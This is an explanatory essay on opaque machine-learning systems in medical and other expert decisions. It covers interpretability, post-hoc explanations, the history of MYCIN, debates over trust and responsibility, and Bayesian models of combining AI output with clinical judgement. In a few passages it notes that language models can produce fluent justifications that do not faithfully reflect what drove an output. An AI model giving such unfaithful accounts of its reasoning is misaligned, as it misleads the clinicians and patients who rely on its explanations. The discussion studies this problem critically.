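# Opaque AI in expert decisions and public trust

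## What opacity is and why it is said to obstruct joint decisions

In writing about artificial intelligence, opacity means that a person cannot find out why a system gave a particular output. The word comes up mostly with machine learning, where a program derives the rules that lead from input to output from examples, instead of engineers writing them. Doctors, loan officers and soldiers now work with such systems, and in many of these settings a person still makes the final decision. Since the 1970s, researchers have worried that someone who cannot see the reasons behind a machine's advice will use the advice badly, and that the people affected will not accept the result.

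A radiologist is reading a chest X-ray. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes, has given the same X-ray a score of 0.87 for cancer. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that she would have put down to an old infection, and she has to decide what to do with the score.

### From pixels to a score

The classifier is a deep neural network, which is essentially a very long chain of simple arithmetic. The X-ray enters as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes a million numbers. The first layer consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b gives max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The next layer does much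 the same with the first layer's results, and so on up to the output layer, which turns the last total into a score between 0 and 1. Müller (2025) explains in *Deep opacity in AI* that a network counts as "deep" when it has more than one "hidden" layer between input and output.

An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. They start as random numbers, and developers then run thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses through the network. After each batch, the algorithm works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have brought the scores closer to the right answers, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. An image classifier may have millions of weights, and large language models have many billions.

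Anyone with the file can read all of these weights and could, over many lifetimes, redo the sums by hand. They would get 0.87 again without learning the reason for it. A single weight means nothing by itself, because its effect depends on what thousands of other units pass along for this particular image. Training also doesn't push the units towards the concepts that radiologists use, such as a spiky edge or a calcium deposit. Besold and Uckelman (2018) wrote in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* that no method then guaranteed that a network's internal representations stood for anything people would find meaningful. Researchers have since identified many internal features that people can name, but a list of features falls far short of explaining why one X-ray scored 0.87.

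Some models are interpretable, meaning they are simple enough in form for a person to follow how they reach each output. An example is a checklist that gives two points for a large nodule and one point for a history of smoking, and calls for a biopsy at three. For an opaque model, developers can add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. In radiology this is often a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most. Such an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the model's output. Explanations can look convincing without being faithful, as can the fluent reasons that language models now write beside their answers. In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, an article for the French data protection authority's research lab, Barot (2024) warns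 that such justifications can be wrong even when the answer is right.

### Opaque to whom, and about what

Müller quotes a 2009 definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. The same classifier can therefore be opaque to the radiologist and less so to the engineer who built it.

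Jenna Burrell's 2016 article, the starting point for much of the later literature, traced opacity to three sources, which Besold and Uckelman summarise. The first is secrecy, where a company or state hides how its system works to protect itself and sometimes to deceive. The second is lack of technical skill, since reading code is a specialist skill that most people who receive an output lack. The third is scale and complexity, because the mathematics adjusts an enormous number of quantities at once, which human reasoning does not do.

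Burrell separated these sources because they call for different remedies, a point that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies to AI governance. A court order can end secrecy, and a patient engineer can make up for the radiologist's lack of skill, but neither does much about scale. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that even people with the right training may fail to understand a model because it has too many weights and connections to inspect, and that developers may replace it before anyone finishes reviewing it. They call this opacity in practice. Opacity in principle is worse because no one, developer or user, is in a position to understand the system at all. They think nearly every model trained on large datasets has both kinds.

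Scale is the main obstacle for the radiologist, but secrecy may matter just as much to a person refused a bank loan. Müller uses "shallow opacity" for the case in which the institution could find out the reason but does not disclose it. To the applicant, such a bank looks no different from one that cannot find out.

A radiologist can judge the classifier even if she doesn't know why it gave this X-ray 0.87. She may know that it gave the right answer on 88 of every 100 test images, that it does worse on pictures from portable machines, and that its developers trained it only on adults. She may also know its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, about 87 of every 100 X-rays that score 0.87 will show cancer. Barot recommends that developers give users this kind of knowledge, including how they trained a model, where it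 tends to fail and what errors they found in testing, so that users can judge it by its behaviour without understanding its internal workings. But the radiologist still can't tell from this information whether her patient is one of the 87 with cancer or one of the 13 without it. Much of the dispute over opacity is about whether knowledge of the tool can make up for not knowing the reason for its output in a single case.

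### When a person and a machine decide together

In a hybrid decision, a person and an AI system both contribute, and the person usually decides last. Wilson, Lakshmanan and colleagues, in *A Crossroads for Hybrid Human-Machine decision-making*, describe the aim as blending the two decision processes in pursuit of a shared goal. Hatherley (2023) notes in *Data over dialogue* that the American Medical Association uses the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that these systems should assist clinicians rather than replace them.

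The main reason to expect a benefit from combining an expert's judgment with an AI's is that the expert has contextual information, meaning facts that the AI lacks. For example, a radiologist may know that her patient had pneumonia in the spring, while the classifier received only the image.

Two standards for successful joint decisions are easily confused. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose that, out of 100 X-rays, a radiologist alone gets 80 right, a classifier alone gets 88 right, and the radiologist with the classifier gets 85 right. This is augmentation, but the hospital would have done better by taking the classifier's answer every time. Synergy would require the radiologist with the classifier to get at least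 89 right.

Trust is also distinct from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system, and researchers measure it by what people say. They measure reliance by whether people actually follow the system's output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how experiments measure both, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that a person can have one without the other. A radiologist may distrust the classifier but follow it anyway at the end of a long shift, or praise it in a questionnaire but repeatedly overrule it at work.

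Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance, or automation bias, is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance, or automation neglect, is giving too little weight to correct output. Raees and Papangelis observe that a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system can perform well without relying on it appropriately, because she is not telling good advice from bad. In the example, blind acceptance yields 88. To exceed that, the radiologist has to correct more mistakes than she introduces by wrongly overruling the classifier.

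Another, less obvious error, called signal dependence neglect, is to treat the AI's output and one's own judgement as independent evidence when both rest partly on the same facts. If her suspicion and the classifier's score both rest on the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### From MYCIN to explainable AI

The worry about missing reasons is older than deep learning. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. MYCIN was an expert system whose medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules supplied by specialists. One rule, in English, is that if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN group's history of this work, the first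 explanation command was a debugging aid that displayed the rule then in use in programming code. The group then realized that a doctor could use the same rule in English.

The finished version went further. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program prints the rule it is using: if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the infection was caught outside the hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain of rules, while HOW moves down it, in one case to a fact the doctor had entered earlier. Scott and colleagues held that both experts and non-experts seeking advice are more likely to accept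 a program that can explain its actions. The concern therefore covered both groups from early on. The group's history gives another reason for it, which is that doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do and so must understand why a recommendation is appropriate.

Doctors seemed to agree that explanations matter. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians, 85 of whom had signed up for a course on medical computing. The physicians rated a system's ability to explain its advice highest of 15 requirements, with an average of 1.42 on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. The sample leaned towards doctors interested in computing, and few of them are likely to have used such a system, so the survey shows what they expected to want, not whether explanations would have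 improved their decisions.

MYCIN's rules were readable, but the system lacked what the group called support knowledge, the underlying mechanism that makes a rule's conclusion follow from its conditions. A student could therefore read an entire rule without learning why it held.

Systems that learned from data then replaced those built on hand-written rules. Wilson and colleagues date this shift to the 1990s and the rise of deep learning to the 2010s, starting with computer vision. Performance improved a great deal, but the systems no longer had a written rule to print. In 2018, Besold and Uckelman wrote that more interpretable methods generally performed worse and that competing companies would probably choose performance. Other researchers dispute that this trade-off is necessary.

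DARPA, the US military's research agency, responded with a programme on explainable AI, which it formulated in 2015, started in 2017 and ended in 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Slides by the programme's manager, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), list questions that a user might put to a system, including "Why did you do that?", which is about one output, and "When do you fail?", which is about the tool. The programme was meant to produce answers to both. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha) states its goal as models that end users could understand and "appropriately" trust.

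By 2021 the idea had appeared in general surveys of the field. AI100's *What are the most promising opportunities for AI?*, part of that year's report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, states that users must understand an AI system and its limitations "to trust and use it appropriately". It also reports that, in several recent studies, teams of people and AI often did no better than the AI alone. The statement about understanding is loose, because a radiologist who knows a classifier's error rates and weak spots understands its limitations but may still not know why it gave a particular X-ray a score of 0.87.

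### The argument, step by step

Put together, these concerns make an argument with two conclusions.

1. In many fields the most accurate tools are deep networks, and their users cannot find out why they gave a particular output.
2. An expert who cannot find out why a tool gave an output cannot tell whether that output is right in the case at hand.
3. An expert who does not know which facts an output already reflects cannot properly combine it with her own judgement and contextual information.

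Conclusion A, about experts: experts with opaque tools will overrely or underrely on them, and their hybrid decisions will fall short of synergy.

4. People are willing to depend on a decision about them only if somebody can give them the reasons for it.
5. An expert who has followed an opaque tool cannot give those reasons.

Conclusion B, about the public: people will not trust the decisions that experts make with opaque tools.

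Those who press the argument usually add a practical claim:

6. Interpretable models or post-hoc explanations can supply the missing reasons, and will thereby improve both the decisions and the trust.

Some early evidence supports Premise 2. Barot describes a 1999 experiment in which Goodwin and Fildes gave decision-makers forecasts of marketing trends. The participants mostly ignored reliable forecasts, and when they tried to correct them, they did no better than the system. Goodwin and Fildes noted that a bare score or percentage is hard to contest, but this problem comes from the format of the output and would apply to a very simple formula as much as to a deep network. The premise is more plausible for some tasks than for others. If the classifier marks a spot on the X-ray, the radiologist can look at the spot again even if the classifier gives no reasons. If it predicts that the patient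 will die within five years, there is nothing to look at, and she may well disregard the number, as field researchers have watched some radiologists do with the outputs of real tools.

The pneumonia example illustrates premise 3 most clearly. The old infection is a good reason to lower the score of 0.87 if the score rests on the shadow alone, but it is irrelevant if the score rests on something elsewhere in the image. The radiologist cannot tell which is true, so she does not know how much her own knowledge should change her judgment.

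Premises 4 and 5 concern justification. Müller argues that when a bank's system rejects an application, the applicant who asks "why?" wants reasons that would justify the decision, not just an account of its causes. Besold and Uckelman compare the reply that the algorithm returned a "no" to a parent's "Because I said so". European data protection law also supports this view, although lawyers dispute how far its right to an explanation extends. Still, premise 4 is a strong claim about what people want. Patients accept many blood tests that neither they nor their doctors could explain in detail, and their trust may rest on the doctor or on the test's record.

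Conclusion A has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, experts cannot achieve synergy with an opaque tool at all, so one solid case of synergy would refute it. On the weak reading, experts do worse than they would if they had the reasons, and only comparing the same experts with and without reasons can settle whether this is true. Wood and Rebera accept that opacity can lower trust and hamper cooperation between people and machines, but they hold that people with good practical judgement and a minimum of knowledge about a system can still use it responsibly. Claim 6 needs separate evidence, because premises 1 to 5 could all be true even if the available explanations were unfaithful, or if experts followed explained outputs as uncritically as unexplained ones.

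## Philosophical arguments over whether experts need reasons from a machine

Philosophers and medical ethicists have argued over whether an expert can judge a machine's output without the reasons for it, and whether she can answer for a decision based on it. They mostly use invented cases, in which they can make an opaque tool as accurate as they like.

### When the output contradicts the doctor

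One starting point of *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) is a case from Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens. A dermatologist is 80 percent sure that a patient has skin disease X, but a classifier that is right as often as she is gives disease Y a score of 0.8. If the patient has only one disease, at least one of the two is wrong. The dermatologist cannot tell which, because their records are equally good and she cannot see the classifier's grounds to compare them with her own.

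Philosophers who study disagreement between equally competent people offer two rules that could apply when a doctor disagrees with a classifier. On the equal weight view, she should count its opinion as much as her own. If X and Y are the only candidate diseases, and one of them gives X a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2, averaging leaves each disease at 0.5, which doesn't tell her what to prescribe. On the steadfast view, she may keep her own belief, but then the classifier has contributed nothing. Grote and Berens called the choice between the two views a stalemate and thought deference reasonable mainly for novices, although Pozzi and colleagues count them among those who would defer to the machine.

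Developers can fix part of this problem without making the network give reasons. Deep networks are often overconfident, so a network that gives a score of 0.8 may be right only 65 times in 100. Developers can measure that gap and correct the score. But a corrected score can't replace a conversation with a human colleague, in which each says what they saw and one of them changes their mind. *The Deception of Certainty* compares an expert who disagrees with a network to a novice whose two experts contradict each other. This comparison understates the dermatologist's ability to resolve the conflict, since a dermatologist can at least look at the skin again.

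Pozzi and colleagues think such cases are too tidy. In their example, a 75-year-old patient with a history of stomach or bowel bleeding and chronic kidney disease has a small clot in a lung artery. Untreated lung clots kill up to 30 percent of patients, but small ones may not need treatment, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. An imaginary system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The experienced Dr. Parker would give none and watch the patient closely. PE-TER has compared the patient with the records of many similar ones, while Dr. Parker has heard him describe his bad experiences with blood thinners. The two recommendations may differ because they rest on different facts, or because one gives more weight to the danger of a bleed. If so, neither PE-TER nor Dr. Parker has necessarily made a mistake.

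No simple rule handles this well, because always deferring to PE-TER would discard what the patient told Dr. Parker, and always overruling it would discard whatever it detected and she missed. Pozzi and colleagues recall a rollercoaster accident at the British theme park Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, would call in another doctor whenever the machine contradicts the first. But treatment for a clot can't wait long, and the second doctor might propose a third treatment. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* also calls for a set procedure, and warns against making patients decide between two authorities they cannot assess.

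Pozzi and colleagues would rather Dr. Parker treat the conflict as a prompt to think again. She might then settle on a short course of blood thinners. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when the system is opaque. If PE-TER factored in the bleeding history and still recommended the full dose, she should worry more about the clot. If it didn't, she already knows something relevant that the recommendation left out. A list of the system's inputs would show her whether the bleeding history was included, but not how much it affected the recommendation.

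### What a track record can justify

MYCIN's builders wanted their system to justify its advice, and later researchers on expert systems spelled out what that takes. As *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) describes it, the justification has to show how a finding rests on a causal model of the field and on the field's principles. London replies that medicine often has no such model. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes him pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that nobody is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. Patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows why it does.

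Opaque AI is comparable to aspirin in that a doctor can use either without knowing how it works. But a doctor who gives aspirin this way still knows why she is giving it to this patient: he is in pain, he has no stomach ulcer, and trials show that the drug helps. If an opaque system recommended aspirin for him, it would replace that part of her reasoning too. Drug trials also measure whether patients get better, whereas tests of a classifier usually measure only how often its labels are correct.

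Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque tools with a general theory of justified belief. Reliabilism, in philosophy, is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. People were right to believe their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. Durán and Jongsma apply this to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism. Their example is "dose-AI", an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may believe its results if there is good evidence that it is reliable, and that evidence can come from four places:

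- comparison of its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result merely reflects some quirk of the model
- the history of successful and failed uses
- the judgement of experts in the field

The formal condition compares two probabilities. Put in symbols, it is

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that has been lucky so far).

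This explains why a good record is worth more than a lucky streak, but it sets no minimum and is about results in general.

Suppose that dose-AI chose the right dose for 950 of 1,000 past patients, but for only 35 of the 50 who had kidney disease. If the next patient has kidney disease, the doctor could correctly cite a reliability of 95 percent, based on all past patients, or 70 percent, based on those with kidney disease. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to use the reference class problem. Narrowing the group to match the patient more closely leaves fewer past cases to judge from, and eventually none.

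Reasons wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because even a fully interpretable model can be wrong 5 times in 100, but they could help a doctor judge an individual recommendation. If she learns that the model based a dose largely on body weight, and she knows that her patient is carrying ten litres of excess fluid, she has grounds to reject that dose however well the model did on the other thousand patients. The model's track record could give her such grounds only if someone had tested it on patients like hers.

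To people who want explanations instead, Durán and Jongsma reply that a heat map comes from a second program, and the doctor needs some reason to believe that this program describes the original correctly. If she has to look inside the second program to find out, she faces the same problem she had with the first. They write that their theory does not require transparency, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

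They also don't think that a justified belief settles what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. To be safe, one doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of this compelling. But in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, they examined the gap between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it, and still saw reasons for fear.

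The reliabilist defence depends on someone being able to check whether the outputs were right. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) examine a case where this is difficult. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio dishes, samples the sky so sparsely that many very different pictures of a black hole fit the same data. Opaque machine learning could speed up the analysis, which runs years behind the observations. Doboszewski and Elder would trust it only where other methods independently check the results, and they see little need for explainable models where such checks exist.

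Hospitals can meet that condition for a cancer score, which a biopsy can check within days, but not for a five-year survival forecast, which can't be checked in time. Sometimes a person can check an output just by looking. In an example from Wood and Rebera, a security system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and the person reviewing the video sees that he has no weapon. The reviewer doesn't need the system's reasons, but does need time to look, which an autonomous weapon would not allow.

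Mathematics has the clearest way to check an AI's answer. In 2026 AI systems solved major open problems, and some of the proofs were in a formal language that a computer can check line by line. A proof that passes is correct, regardless of how the system found it or whether anyone can follow it. Yet 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and colleagues accepted that AI can solve such problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Checking that a proof is correct does not provide that understanding. Most patients would settle for the right treatment, but their doctors have to teach, learn and answer questions, and a correct output may not be enough for that.

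### Answering for the decision

According to *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, being a responsible professional includes being able to retrace the steps that led to a diagnosis, or at least reconstruct them afterwards. A doctor can't retrace a step that was an algorithm's opaque output. Professional guidance still holds her responsible for the decision, but *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* finds that principle strained where clinicians cannot realistically question the system.

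Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who favours treatment X when an opaque system with a better record than any doctor recommends treatment Y. If she stays with X, she knowingly picks the option that is probably worse. If she switches to Y, she acts against her own judgement without learning what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues, following the philosopher Bernard Williams, see this as a loss of integrity. She might also make up a rationale for Y, deceiving both herself and the patient.

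Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for machines they don't understand. Few could explain how an MRI scanner works, but they control it well enough to be held responsible for using it. Durán and Jongsma also think patients need an explanation of the treatment and its risks, not of the algorithm. The scanner example does show that a person can be responsible for using an opaque tool. But a radiologist interprets the scanner's image herself and can point to the shadow that worried her, whereas a classifier's output is already an interpretation. She can still say how often the tool had been right for similar patients, what else she checked, and why waiting seemed riskier. That may satisfy a patient who is deciding about surgery, but not one who has just lost a healthy kidney.

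Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020) argue in *Shaping Our Tools* that professionals should be able to challenge a system's output, not just receive an explanation of it. For example, a program might use 500 facts about each patient to sort them into low, medium and high risk of breast cancer. A list of all 500 facts would help nobody. It would be more useful to tell a doctor why a patient was rated high rather than medium, because she would then know which facts would have to be wrong for the rating to change. If she knows that one of them is mistaken, she has grounds to challenge the rating.

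Another reply is that people don't meet this standard either. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people are often wrong about why they made a decision and invent reasons afterwards, so regulators who insist on transparent machines apply a double standard. Experiments also suggest that people overestimate how well they understand human experts. Ross (2022) reports in *AI and the expert* that other philosophers accept that the standard for machines is higher and think it should be.

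Ross would compare AI with specialists rather than with ordinary people. A family that leaves home because of a hurricane forecast acts responsibly, even though none of them could reproduce the meteorologist's reasoning. A patient would need something like a medical education to fully understand his doctor's thinking. Ross thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a process deserves their trust, and that other signs may work just as well. This account fits the patient well but the doctor less so, because she is an expert herself. She has a competing judgement, and facts about the patient that the system may lack, so she has to decide how to combine two opinions.

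A human colleague also differs from an opaque model in a way that doesn't require her to know how she reaches her judgements. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* accepts that a specialist who recognises a lesion at a glance can't say how she did it, but notes that others can still question her and hold her to account. If a doctor asks her, "Did you know that he had pneumonia in the spring?", an honest "no" is useful even if she can't explain how she reads X-rays. A language model attached to a classifier could also answer, but its answer might not reflect how the classifier reached its result.

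### Reasons that make the doctor better

Lim and colleagues add an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's duty to explain. When people argue well, they examine each other's reasons and sometimes improve their own beliefs. Lim and colleagues call this critical engagement and think a doctor can do something similar with a transparent model, even though the model can't argue back. In their main case, a doctor plans one treatment and the model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, finds that the patient's ethnic group has a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her plan.

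Lim and colleagues admit that the patient would have done equally well if the doctor had followed an opaque model. The model's reasons give the doctor knowledge she can use for the next patient, and a chance to notice when the model has wrongly linked a disease to ethnicity. In another of their cases, a nurse suspects a cardiac arrest but cannot say why. The model also predicts one and identifies the breathing pattern behind its prediction, so the nurse then knows what to listen for.

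Their evidence that people learn this way comes mostly from research rather than bedside practice. A model that predicted outcomes after cardiac arrest picked out creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and researchers built it into a new score for deciding which patients should go on a heart-lung machine. A weaker example of theirs is the finding that models could detect a patient's race from X-rays when trained professionals could not, even after allowing for age, build and tissue density. This ability was surprising, but the finding didn't teach anyone which features of the images the models were using.

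Some reasons are also hard to engage with. Critics imagine a patient, Hal, for whom a system recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy because he plays badminton. Lim and colleagues suggest that badminton may stand for an active life, and that Hal's doctor could use it to start a conversation about what he wants. Perhaps so, but the doctor would be guessing at a meaning that the explanation doesn't contain, which is close to the made-up rationale that Lim and colleagues warn against elsewhere.

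Lim and colleagues argue that nobody should be reassured when a language model writes sensible justifications for an opaque system's recommendations. They compare this to a doctor who employs a brilliant speechwriter to defend all her decisions, including the bad ones. They therefore count a model as transparent only if it is interpretable or comes with a highly faithful explanation, and they leave open whether such explanations are possible for the most accurate systems. They conclude that critical engagement is a reason to prefer transparent tools, but that greater accuracy can outweigh it. It also counts for less in an emergency, when there is little time to think.

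### Counting the people who use the tool

London argues that less accurate models put patients at risk, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models, without assurance of some compensating benefit, "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley and colleagues reply that preferring a more accurate model to one that doctors understand could itself be such a prejudice. A model's output affects patients through the decisions of doctors, who may ignore it, so a less accurate model that doctors understand could lead to better care.

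Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Out of 100 patients, doctors alone get 80 right, an opaque model 92 and an interpretable model 88. If doctors follow the opaque model half the time, with no skill at choosing which half, and otherwise use their own judgement, they get 0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 80 = 86 right. If they follow the interpretable model nine times out of ten, they get 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 80 = 87.2. They would do better with the opaque model if they followed it more than 60 percent of the time.

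The argument depends on how people behave. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which experts reject algorithms' advice more often when the algorithms seem opaque to them. They also cite interviews with pathologists, some of whom wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas and didn't mind if it was often wrong, since they would look for themselves. Because a tool can't help anyone if nobody uses it, they say, designers have to account for doctors' preference for interpretable tools, even if that preference is a prejudice.

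That is a fair reply to London, but it doesn't prove that interpretable tools are better. Training might persuade doctors to follow an accurate opaque model more often, with a much smaller drawback than losing four correct answers in every hundred. The calculation above also leaves out the possibility that readable reasons make doctors follow a model when it is wrong. And the choice between accuracy and interpretability may arise less often than both sides assume, since the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models can often match opaque ones.

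### Trusting people and relying on tools

Philosophers usually define trust as more than a willingness to depend on something. A man who relies on a ladder may be hurt if a rung breaks, but the ladder hasn't betrayed him. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI’s trust in humans* describes trust as depending on others in the expectation that they will act competently and in good faith. On this view, people merely rely on a thing when they expect it to keep working but have no expectations about its intentions.

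It is unclear whether relying on medical AI is a matter of trust or of confidence. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, a panel of experts defined trust in such systems as giving them discretionary power over a task, and agreed that anyone who does so is open to betrayal. Betrayal is an odd thing to fear from a program that scores X-rays. According to *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, some scholars would instead speak of "confidence", meaning the belief that what has happened before will happen again. A track record can support that belief even if the system gives no reasons for its outputs.

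Understanding a decision is different from believing it was made in good faith, so the public might need something other than reasons. If an insurer turns down claims with a simple, accurate and fully published formula, a customer can follow every step and still not trust the company, because he thinks it chose the formula to save money. Conversely, a patient may accept an opaque scan reading from a doctor who has looked after him for years. Reasons can help expose bad faith, for example by showing that the formula counts people's postcodes against them, but they can't create good faith.

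In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list among their critics' main concerns that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust. In their original article, they had already doubted that transparency would provide the rest, citing a few interview studies in which patients' reasons for accepting medical AI included a reliable system, properly trained doctors and a doctor's continued part in the decision. For *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people with a stake in software for diagnosing rare diseases. They likewise treat trust as partly a matter of knowledge and partly one of relationships.

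Surveys that ask whether people "trust AI" rarely distinguish trust in the software from trust in the institution using it. People who answer "no" may doubt that the software works, in which case a published error rate could change their minds. Or they may distrust the hospital that bought it and want to know who checks its results and whether anyone would tell them about a mistake.

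## Mathematical models of combining a prediction with expert judgement

Much of the dispute over track records and reasons is about what a doctor must know before an unexplained prediction can help her. Mathematical models of this problem start with an ideally rational expert, who never makes an error of reasoning. If even such an expert can't tell what to do with a prediction, better training in logic won't solve the problem.

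### One piece of evidence or two

Suppose half of the patients similar to the one a doctor is seeing have a certain disease, so the odds before any examination are 1 to 1. The doctor's findings are four times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the odds by four and gets 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. An AI system then reports that its evidence also favours the disease 4 to 1.

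If the two sets of evidence are independent, she multiplies again and gets 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If the AI has used only evidence she has already counted, such as the same shadow on the same X-ray, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

Suppose also that treating a healthy patient does nine times as much harm as treating a sick one does good. She should then treat only when the odds that the patient is sick are better than 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent. She should therefore treat this patient if the evidence is independent and hold off if it is shared, even though the AI's output is the same in both cases.

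Whether the doctor and the AI rely on the same evidence can matter more when a disease is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one person in 1,000 has the disease, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70 percent of the sick and 1 percent of the healthy. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 percent. A second flag raises it to 83.1 percent if the two flags are independent, but leaves it at 6.5 percent if both always respond to the same evidence.

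The doctor can find out which case is typical without knowing the AI's reasons, but she needs a joint record of her own judgement, the AI's output and the true diagnosis for many past patients. She can look up the patients for whom she and the AI each favoured the disease 4 to 1, and count whether about 94 in 100 had it or about 80. She can't work this out from the AI's accuracy on its own, which is what developers usually publish.

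A joint record still gives only an average. Suppose that in 50 of 100 such patients the AI picked up something new, and in the other 50 it relied on the same shadow the doctor saw. About 47 of the first 50 have the disease and 40 of the other 50, so the overall rate is 87 percent, which is below the threshold, and she treats nobody. If she knew which patients were which, she would treat the first 50. Counting each successful treatment as a gain of 1 and each unnecessary one as a loss of 9, the net benefit would be 47 − 3 × 9 = 20. She loses this benefit because of opacity itself, since the loss remains even when she knows exactly how reliable the AI is. A faithful explanation would prevent the loss even if it covered only whether the AI relied on the shadow.

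### Counting the same evidence twice

A real doctor may not consider whether the AI used the same evidence she did. If she multiplies by four again, she will be too confident whenever it did. This error is called signal dependence neglect, which economists treat as a form of "correlation neglect". *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists make this error and also give the AI's predictions too little weight.

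These two errors can partly cancel. A doctor who discounts the AI's evidence from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 1, and then multiplies, ends up at 8 to 1, or 89 percent, and withholds treatment. That decision is correct if the evidence is shared, although she is still overconfident, but wrong if the evidence is independent.

Amin and colleagues work out when double counting does enough harm to make the AI worse than useless. They picture all the evidence about a case as a large pool of equally informative clues. The doctor has some of the clues, the AI has some, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. The more clues someone has, the higher their precision, which is the inverse of the variance of their error. If the doctor combines everything as though no clue appeared twice, her expected squared error is

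1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

Here τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H is the precision of the doctor's clues, and τ_A is the precision of the AI's clues. Without the AI, the doctor's error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H).

Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, so the doctor alone has an error of 0.5, and τ_A is 0.5, so the weaker AI alone has an error of 0.667. With an overlap of 0.4, the doctor using the AI has an error of 0.464. This is synergy, because the error is lower than either achieves alone, even though she is reasoning badly. With an overlap of 0.7, her error rises to 0.512, and she would do better without the AI. An ideal user with the same AI and the same overlap would have an error of 0.486.

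In this model, an AI always helps the doctor if she already has less than half of its clues. If this overlap, λ, is more than half, the AI helps only if τ_A is greater than (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.8 when λ is 0.7. If λ is above a higher limit, which is three quarters with these numbers, synergy is impossible however good the AI becomes.

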